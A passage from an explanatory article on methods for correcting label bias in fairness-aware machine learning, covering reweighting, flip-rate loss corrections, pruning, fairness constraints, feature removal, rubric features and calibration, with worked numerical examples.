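Reweighting fails if the bias has a different form. Suppose 40% of the group's positive labels flip to negative whatever the person's features, so that a 50% chance of a positive label becomes 30% and a 90% chance becomes 54%. Multiplying the weight of positive labels by 2⅓ restores the first figure to 50% but raises the second only to 73%. The model may still sort people correctly if the two classes are clearly different, but its probabilities will be wrong.

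Favier and colleagues show that an older method by Kamiran and Calders, which weights cases so that the label no longer depends on group, reverses a form of sample bias. They therefore expected it to fail against label bias, and it did in their simulations. It also did worse than expected against sample bias, which they could explain only tentatively.

Reweighting can also miss label bias entirely when people are missing from the data. Blum and Stangl give an example, applied here to 1,200 applicants, of whom 300 are qualified. The dataset omits two-thirds of the 900 unqualified applicants, leaving 300, and half of the qualified ones get a negative label. The positive rate in the data is then 150 out of 600, or 25%, the same as the true rate. A method that compares rates would therefore change nothing, although half of the qualified applicants have the wrong label.

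### Losses adjusted for flip rates

A developer who knows each group's flip rates can change the loss (the total disagreement between predictions and labels, which training reduces) so that its average is the same as with the true labels. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* describes two standard ways to do this.

A backward correction changes how each label counts. In group 1 of case 1, 40% of misbehaving pupils have no suspension and nobody else has a wrong label. The correction counts each suspended pupil as 1⅔ positive labels minus ⅔ of a negative one. With 1,000 pupils, the totals are then

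positive: 120 × 1⅔ = 200

negative: 880 − 120 × ⅔ = 800,

which match the true numbers. The subtraction removes the 80 misbehaving pupils whom the record counts as well behaved.

A forward correction changes the prediction instead. The model predicts misbehaviour, and the training program converts that prediction into an expected suspension rate before comparing it with the record. For group 1, a prediction of 20% becomes 20% × 60% = 12%. This matches the record, so training leaves the prediction at 20%.

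Both corrections can produce impossible results if the assumed flip rates are wrong. If schools suspended 70% of the pupils with certain features in group 1, dividing by 60% would put their chance of misbehaving at 117%. Such a figure would be a warning, but a wrong flip rate often gives a plausible answer, as in case 2.

Peer loss, one of the methods that require less information, needs only the sum of the two flip rates when labels are yes or no. Wang and colleagues have adapted it for groups with different flip rates.

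### Pruning suspect labels

Pruning deletes a case if a model trained on other cases confidently predicts a different label. If one group has many more wrong labels than another, a single model for both may learn that group's errors or apply the wrong confidence threshold. Li and colleagues have therefore proposed fitting a separate model to each group.

Even perfect pruning would not restore the true rates. In case 1, the wrong labels belong to 120 misbehaving pupils in group 0 and 80 in group 1. Deleting these pupils' records leaves 80 suspensions among 880 pupils (9%) in group 0 and 120 among 920 (13%) in group 1. Every remaining label is correct, but the deletions have replaced label bias with sample bias. Correcting the wrong labels instead, as Sariola and colleagues tried to do in the hiring study, would give the true rate of 20% in both groups.

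Missing cases matter less when the features almost determine the true label. A model that has seen enough correctly labelled photographs of cats can learn to recognise cats without the mislabelled ones. Missing cases matter more in predicting misbehaviour, because pupils with the same features often behave differently and a model can rarely predict with confidence what any one of them will do.

### Fairness constraints as a correction

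A fairness constraint forces a model to satisfy a criterion such as equal opportunity during training. If the training labels are biased, the constraint can make the model more accurate when measured against the true labels, although developers usually expect it to reduce accuracy somewhat.

Blum and Stangl explain how label bias can lead a model to reject a whole group. Suppose the best possible rule would accept 800 applicants from an advantaged group and 200 from a disadvantaged one, and 90% of the accepted applicants in each group are really qualified. The advantaged group's labels are all correct, so 720 of its 800 applicants have positive labels. In the disadvantaged group, half of the 180 qualified applicants are wrongly labelled negative, which leaves 90 positive labels and 110 negative ones. An unconstrained model that can tell the groups apart will reject all 200, because rejecting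 them matches 110 labels and accepting them matches only 90.

Equal opportunity requires the model to accept the same share of positively labelled applicants in both groups, so to reject the 200 it would also have to reject the 800. Accepting all 1,000 matches 720 + 90 = 810 labels, and rejecting them matches only 190, so the constrained model accepts them, as the best rule does.

The proof that equal opportunity recovers the best rule in general requires strong conditions. The best rule must accept the same share of each group and make mistakes equally often in both, with those mistakes spread evenly. Together, these conditions imply equal base rates. The flipped labels must be a random selection of the disadvantaged group's positive labels. That group also can't be too large, and the true labels can't be too hard to predict. If the group makes up at most a third of the population and the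 best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, equal opportunity recovers that rule even if nearly all the group's positive labels have flipped.

The constraint can do great harm when the disadvantaged group is larger. If 900 of the 1,000 applicants belonged to it and 80% of its qualified members had the wrong label, accepting everyone would match only 90 + 162 = 252 labels. Rejecting everyone would match the other 748, so the constrained model would reject both groups.

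Equalized odds does not work here because it also requires equal false positive rates, and the 90 mislabelled applicants count as false positives when the model accepts them. The best rule therefore seems to violate equalized odds, so enforcing the constraint leads to a worse rule.

Researchers disagree about whether demographic parity can correct label bias. Blum and Stangl call it inadequate both for label bias and for people missing from the data. Favier and colleagues find that it works for label bias when base rates are equal, because wrong labels do not change who is in the dataset. A model that predicts the truth then has the same average prediction for both groups, in both the biased and the unbiased data.

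Favier and colleagues seem to be right about this. In Blum and Stangl's own model, the best rule accepts the same share of each group, and flipping labels leaves that share unchanged. The counterexample Blum and Stangl work through involves people missing from the data, not wrong labels.

Demographic parity overcorrects when people are missing from the dataset. In the earlier example of sample bias, the dataset lacks half of group 0's misbehaving pupils, so a perfect model would flag 11% of the pupils in group 0 and 20% of those in group 1. To make the shares equal, it would have to flag well-behaved pupils in group 0 or leave misbehaving ones in group 1 unflagged. In the simulations by Favier and colleagues, a method that pushes models towards parity worked best overall against label bias but overcorrected for sample bias.

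None of these constraints is safe when base rates may differ. In case 2, demographic parity would make the model predict equal rates of misbehaviour for groups whose actual rates differ.

### When removing a feature helps

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that an extra feature can make predictions worse. Their proof also gives a rule for correction, which is to drop a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is positively related to the recorded label and negatively related to the true label, or the reverse.

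For example, suppose two groups of defendants have the same ages and numbers of past arrests, but one group comes from heavily policed areas. In that group 20% reoffend, and police arrest 60% of the reoffenders. In the other group 25% reoffend, and police arrest 40% of them. The recorded reoffending rates are then 12% and 10%. A model that uses the area will rate people from heavily policed areas as higher risk, although their true risk is lower. If the model doesn't use the area and the two groups are the same size, it predicts 11% for everyone. That is still far too low, but the model no longer rates the lower-risk group as higher risk.

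Recorded data show how a feature relates to the recorded label, but not how it relates to the true one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this difficulty with 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county, using real rearrests as the recorded label and simulated reoffending as the true one. Leaving the area out of the model improved predictions of reoffending when they assumed that, among people with the same age and arrest record, those from heavily policed areas reoffended less. It made predictions worse when they assumed that those people reoffended sufficiently more.

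Their more general theorem also covers features unrelated to the truth, such as race in case 1. If race is the only feature, dropping it changes the predictions from 8% and 12% to 10% for everyone, which reduces the average squared error because the truth is 20% in both groups. In case 2, the same change increases the error, because race helps to predict misbehaviour there. A developer with only the suspension records can't tell whether dropping race will reduce the error or increase it.

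### Building features from a rubric

Removing features one at a time is impractical when a model reads whole documents. Isley and colleagues started instead from what admissions officers say they look for. With staff at the master's programme, they drew up a rubric of 396 measures: 335 from transcripts (such as grades in particular courses), 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. Language models then scored every application on these measures.

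A model predicted gender with an AUC of 61.7% from the rubric features and 99.6% from the text embeddings. As the team added more bias in favour of men to the labels, models trained on the rubric features still gave almost the same scores to male and female versions of an application.

The team compared this with two ways of removing gender from the embeddings. Orthogonalization removes whatever correlates with gender, which pushes the model towards admitting men and women in proportion to their numbers among applicants. This penalizes whichever group is better qualified. The resulting models still had moderate bias and chose applicants with lower true scores than the rubric models did.

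Marginalization averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. Swapping the gender doesn't change this average, but the average can still be unfair. Here, averaging removed the embedding model's slight preference for female versions, a preference that probably only made up for qualifications the embeddings missed. After adjusting for the rubric, the team found no significant difference between the admissions scores of men and women (0.17 points, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.41).

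At every level of added bias, the rubric models selected the group that was most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores. The embedding models predicted the biased labels more accurately, so a developer with only those labels would have chosen the worse model.

This comparison favours the rubric because the team based it on the guide that officers use to assign the scores that the experiment treats as the truth. The test with first-year grades is more independent. There, too, rubric models selected students with higher grades than embedding models did, and the gender mix of the selected students changed less as the bias grew.

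A rubric also can't protect against bias in the weight given to its own measures. To test this, the team rewarded applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and penalized everyone else. The rubric models still gave nearly equal scores to male and female versions of the same application, but they learned to overvalue these majors. With a large enough reward, the applicants they selected had lower true scores than those selected by the embedding models.

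Writing the rubric took repeated work with admissions staff, and someone has to decide which criteria are legitimate. Leaving out group membership can also do harm in medicine, where group membership may help to predict a disease.

### Equal calibration under label bias

An example shows why, as *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* proves, a risk score that is equally calibrated on biased labels is miscalibrated on the true ones. Suppose schools treat the groups as in case 1, and 12% of the pupils with a certain score receive a suspension in each group. Their true rates of misbehaviour are

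group 0: 12% ÷ 40% = 30%

group 1: 12% ÷ 60% = 20%.

The score passes the test on suspensions but understates group 0's misbehaviour relative to group 1's. If the flip rates were the same in both groups, a score equally calibrated on the recorded labels would also be equally calibrated on the true ones.

The team's remedy adds a penalty to the loss. While the main model trains, two small models estimate the true label, one from the score alone and the other from the score and the group. Both use the flip rates to allow for wrong labels. If knowing the group improves the estimate, the same score means different things in different groups, and the penalty rises.

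The team reports that, across eight datasets, the method narrowed the calibration gap by up to 7.2 percentage points without a significant loss of accuracy overall. In the Adult income data, with noise added to the labels, the gap between men and women fell from 0.029 to 0.016 under the usual loss function. A model trained on the true labels had a gap of 0.013.

The results for individual datasets are uneven. For data on law students, the method's smallest gap, 0.050, came from a model whose AUC for predicting who would pass the bar exam was 0.257, worse than guessing. These experiments also gave the method the exact flip rates and used correct labels to choose among models. With estimated flip rates, the penalty still generally reduced the gap, but it helped accuracy less.

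### Writing the assumed bias down

*ProbLog4Fairness* lets users write assumptions about bias as rules in a probabilistic programming language. In its loan example, one rule sets a 21% chance that a creditworthy applicant from a poor neighbourhood is denied the loan because of bias.

A neural network predicts whether the applicant can repay, and the rules convert this prediction into the chance of a recorded loan. Training compares that chance with the data. This is a more readable form of forward correction. When the model is in use, the developer drops the rules and keeps the network's prediction. Someone who disagrees with the 21% can see it and change it, which is harder when the assumption is part of a fairness constraint.

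The method can also preserve real differences between groups. In simulations where the groups differed both in reality and in how they were labelled, it removed only the difference due to labelling, provided the team gave it the right probabilities. The competing methods pushed the whole difference towards zero, including the real part. When the true bias was 30%, assuming a slightly higher or lower figure had little effect on accuracy, but large errors reduced it more.

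The team also used data on 856 students, treating their exam results as the truth. Earlier researchers had primed people to be biased against male students, then asked them to predict these results. A model trained on these predictions with the bias rules was better than the competing corrections at identifying who had really passed, but not as good as a model trained on the real results. The competing corrections looked better when measured against people's biased predictions.

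Training can't determine the flip probabilities along with the network. If both can change, different combinations fit the records equally well, and some of them include a biased network.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the developer must know or assume | Where the method uses each person's group |
|---|---|---|
| Better label | The true label, or a closer proxy, for enough people | Nowhere |
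| Reweighting | How bias changed the odds in each group, or how the true rates compare | Training |
| Adjusted loss or explicit bias rules | Each group's flip rates | Training, and sometimes predictions |
| Pruning | That most labels are right and the features predict the truth well | Training, if each group has its own model |
| Equal opportunity constraint | Equal base rates and random flips | Training, and often predictions |
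| Removing a feature | How the feature is related to the true label | Nowhere |
| Rubric | Which criteria are legitimate | Nowhere |

The last column matters because the law may restrict the use of group membership. Isley and colleagues left gender out of their models partly because a real admissions model probably could not legally include it. Favier and colleagues' corrections have a similar problem, because in practice they amount to using a different cut-off for each group.

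Even a small sample with true labels would help most of these methods. *ProbLog4Fairness* calculates that 184 people with a positive true label are enough to estimate a group's rate of wrong negatives to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. If 20% of pupils misbehave, a district would have to observe about 920 pupils in each group to find 184 who do.

A margin of ten points is still wide. If schools really suspend 60% of group 1's misbehaving pupils, the estimate of that share could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The corrected rate of misbehaviour would then be 24% at the low estimate and 17% at the high one. Halving the margin takes four times as many pupils, or nearly 3,700 in each group.
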